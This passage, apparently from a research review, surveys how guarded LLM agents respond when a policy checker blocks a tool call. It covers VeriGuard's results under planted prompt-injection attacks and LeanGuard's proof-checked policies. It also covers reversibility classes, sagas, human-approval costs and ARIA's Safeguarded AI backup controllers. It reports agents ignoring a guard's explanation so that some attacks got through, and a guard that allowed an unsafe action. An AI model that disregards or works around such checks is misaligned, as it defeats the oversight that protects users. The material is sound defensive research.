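| Block the whole action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Explain the violation and block the tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

This experiment separates the effect of the fallback from that of the check. With the same check, the agent completed between 0% and 63.3% of tasks, depending on the fallback. It completed 61.7% when there were no attacks, so the best fallback recovered essentially all of the completions lost to attacks. Blocking the whole action stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with no check.

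Some attacks got through when the system explained why a tool call failed the check but didn't block it, because the model could ignore the explanation. Blocking the call without explaining why left the model to guess what had gone wrong, which mattered most when the attacker's instructions were in the prompt itself. In that case, the agent completed 0.3% of tasks with blocking alone and 50.5% when the system also gave an explanation.

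Ending the task looks worse in this test than it would in ordinary use, because the test included many attacks and an agent that meets fewer of them would stop less often.

The experiment provides less evidence about the value of the proof. Miculicich and colleagues also tried asking a language model directly whether each action was allowed. This stopped every attack too, but the agent completed only 40.2% of tasks. They attribute VeriGuard's advantage to more precise intervention, which depends on the response to a failed check as well as the check itself.

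### LeanGuard: refusing with or without a reason

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) expresses policies in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. The paper proves that the checker allows a tool call only if it satisfies the policy's logical meaning. Policies can refer to earlier events, so a policy can require an airline agent to look up a booking before cancelling it. If a fact is missing or malformed, the checker rejects the call.

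The researchers tested five language models on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company.

| | No check | Check with a bare refusal | Check with a reason and a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Forbidden calls that ran | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions that later met the rules and ran | – | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

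The first two columns of figures show the combined effect of the check and a bare refusal. Comparing the bare refusal with one that gave a reason isolates the effect of the explanation, which reduced repeated attempts and helped the agents correct more of their calls. It may also have helped them finish more tasks, but the two-point difference could easily be chance (p = 0.13). The evidence for explanations is weaker here than in the VeriGuard experiment, although these tasks contained no planted attacks to recover from.

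Explaining a refusal doesn't help if the rules forbid something that a task needs. When Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change it, success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, mostly because the tasks required changes. Success stayed at about 75% on the telephone company's tasks, which rarely required any.

Sankar and colleagues also developed a program that repairs rejected calls. It searches for a similar call that keeps the user's intent, and proves that the policy allows it. For example, if an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, the program can reduce a proposed spend of 70 to 40. Of 252 rejections caused by a wrong value in the call, the program could repair 88, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these repairs redirected a refund to the original payment method.

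This would give the agent a proven substitute instead of a refusal, but the researchers ran the search only on recorded calls, so nobody knows how much it would help. The proof shows only that the policy allows the new call. A customer who needs 70 units may prefer none to 40, so designers have to specify which changes preserve the user's intent.

### When the safer action fails

The alternative a guard suggests can also be impossible. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes a simulated agent that has to pour water into a mug beside a power strip. The guard blocked the pour and recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried and failed. The guard then estimated that the risk of pouring was below its threshold and let the agent pour. The task failed its safety check.

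The failed attempt hadn't made pouring any safer. A system that suggests alternatives needs to keep the original action blocked until the alternative has worked, and it needs another response if the alternative fails.

### Which actions can an agent take back?

A null action is often easier to find for a software agent than for a drone, because a file stays as it is when the agent stops editing it, whereas a drone may fall if it stops acting. But an agent can't undo an email that the recipient has already read. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which it can restore only in part. If the program restores only the context, the agent may lose its record of the email and send it again.

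Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five classes according to how far someone can reverse them.

| Class | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a file | Act |
| Restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | Making a purchase that the seller will refund for a known fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
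| Hard to recover | Changing someone's access rights | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Publishing confidential information | Never act without authorisation |

They applied this scheme to 536 tools, labelling 333 as having no effect and 115 as irreversible. The labels are only drafts. One of the two authors reviewed 148 of them with an AI system's help. His ratings matched the draft labels in 75 cases and were usually more cautious where they differed.

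Waghmare and Sufi count an action as restorable only if there is a complete record of the earlier state, permission to write it back, and no outsider who has already seen or used the changed version, so an undo command alone isn't enough. Even when these conditions are met, restoring the old state can destroy someone else's work. In their tests, an agent edited a file and another person then changed it. Restoring the saved copy erased the person's change in all eight cases. When the two changes were in separate paragraphs, a program that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit. When they overlapped, it left the file unchanged for someone to resolve.

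### Transactions and compensating actions

A rejection in the middle of a task can leave data half changed. Databases prevent this with transactions, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends the idea to a whole agent task. The system makes the changes final only if the result meets the required conditions, and otherwise reverses them or compensates for them. In tests of *Cordon* (2026), which holds an agent's changes in a temporary area, discarding file changes took a median of about 4 milliseconds.

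A shop can't reverse entries in a bank's records in this way. It can instead use a saga, a method that *POLAR* (2026) traces to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem. A saga divides a long job into small transactions and pairs each with a compensating action that counteracts it. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to language-model agents and stores each step's inputs and results so that the system can compensate for the step much later.

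Suppose a shop has 10 kettles in stock and an agent is selling one for £60.

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve a kettle | Release it |
| 2 | Charge the customer £60 | Refund £60 |
| 3 | Send the order to the warehouse | Cancel the order |

The checker allows the first two steps but rejects the third because the customer hasn't confirmed the delivery address. If the agent does nothing, the customer has paid £60 for a kettle that nobody will send. The saga instead undoes the completed steps in reverse order, refunding the £60 and then releasing the kettle.

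Suppose the agent reserves a kettle, and another customer then buys one. The reservation lowers the stock count from 10 to 9, and the sale lowers it to 8. Releasing the reserved kettle correctly raises the count to 9. Restoring the saved count of 10 would put a kettle on sale that the shop doesn't have.

The refund doesn't restore everything either, because the shop may lose a card fee of, say, £1, and the customer may wait several days for the money. The payment is therefore not restorable, and it is compensable only if the shop accepts the fee and the delay in advance. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that some actions can't be compensated, and requires explicit authorisation for them.

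The saga can also get stuck. If the payment service doesn't reply, the agent can't determine whether it has charged the customer. Charging again might take £120 instead of £60, while a refund might pay out £60 that the shop never received. Sankar and colleagues' system records each call before running it and doesn't automatically repeat a call whose outcome is unknown. This prevents a second charge, but someone still has to check whether the first one went through.

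The checker might also reject the refund, perhaps because refunds need a confirmation from a customer who has already left. The agent then can't complete the sale or reverse it. To avoid this, designers can let the agent take the payment only after proof that a refund will be permitted, just as some machines accept a command only if a checked backup plan will still be available. They could also have the agent confirm the address before charging the card.

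### What it costs to ask a person

Asking a person is sensible for an irreversible action, but answering the requests can take hours. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs and found that their policy would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. At one minute per answer, approving this harmless work would have taken nearly 32 hours. Of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an interruption.

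A simpler policy that asked before every change would have made almost as many requests, 1,895. It would have stopped for approval at 18 of the 29 harmful actions that the researchers could identify in recorded attacks, while the more elaborate policy would have stopped at all 29. But the more elaborate policy would have stopped at the other 11 only because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak. The replay also can't show whether people would have made good decisions, especially after approving hundreds of harmless requests.

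In the kettle example, £60 of the customer's money and a kettle stay out of use while the agent waits for a person to answer. The situation may also change during the wait. Sankar and colleagues therefore tie each approval to one exact call and the current state of the data, and let the agent use that approval only once.

The person may never answer, so the system still needs a default. It could wait an hour, then refund the customer and release the kettle. Designers have to verify that default as they would any other fallback.

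### Backup behaviour in Guaranteed Safe AI

The systems above check calls against rules about tools and data. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking an AI system's effects on the world. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically what the system's outputs would cause, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the model.

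When no proof is available, Dalrymple and colleagues allow weaker guarantees, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes accurate with enough computation. This lowers the standard of evidence but doesn't determine what the system should do when even a weaker guarantee is unavailable. Their guarantee covers the AI and the hardware and software around it, so designers can verify a backup controller as part of the system.

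The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, runs the Safeguarded AI programme. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's director, Ammann, explicitly describes such a backup. The possible systems have a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, and engineers would certify their combined behaviour. This is essentially the Simplex architecture. The programme's plans also include monitors that check whether new observations still fit the world model, since a mismatch could show that a certificate no longer applies.

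One of Ammann's example specifications limits the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. As with the comparison criterion, the strength of that limit depends on how safe doing nothing is.

### How the programme stands now

The programme started in 2024 and aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely. The programme has cancelled its machine-learning research and moved £18 million to tools that help AI systems produce and check proofs. ARIA (2025) said the programme would probably have chosen no team for the cancelled work, because its leaders expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the same capabilities.

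In May 2026, the tools for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme were fully funded, and some money for applications remained. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme's page announces £22 million for eight projects on proofs about software and hardware in real use. Certified systems with backup controllers may follow later. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

### Can anyone build a good enough world model?

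The main doubt about Guaranteed Safe AI is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough, even in principle. Small errors can grow quickly in chaotic systems, and many important effects depend on what people do.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a safety proof covering n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

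(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at 0.1%, the guarantee is about 99% over 10 steps but only 37% over 1,000. The reply is sound, but it helps a backup that reaches a safe state in a few steps much more than an agent that has to work for months. Someone also has to justify the value of ε.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that this ability would mean accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because a system might predict the world well using a model that nobody can inspect. They also say it may be impossible for a model of human behaviour to be both understandable and highly accurate. They suggest modelling a range of ways people might act and requiring the proof to cover them all. But the wider the range, the fewer actions the verifier can approve, and the more often the system will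 need its fallback.

Their last reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but some strategies need far fewer assumptions than others. A refund program needs an accurate model of one payment service, while a proof that an AI system will never harm anyone needs an accurate model of nearly everything the system can affect.
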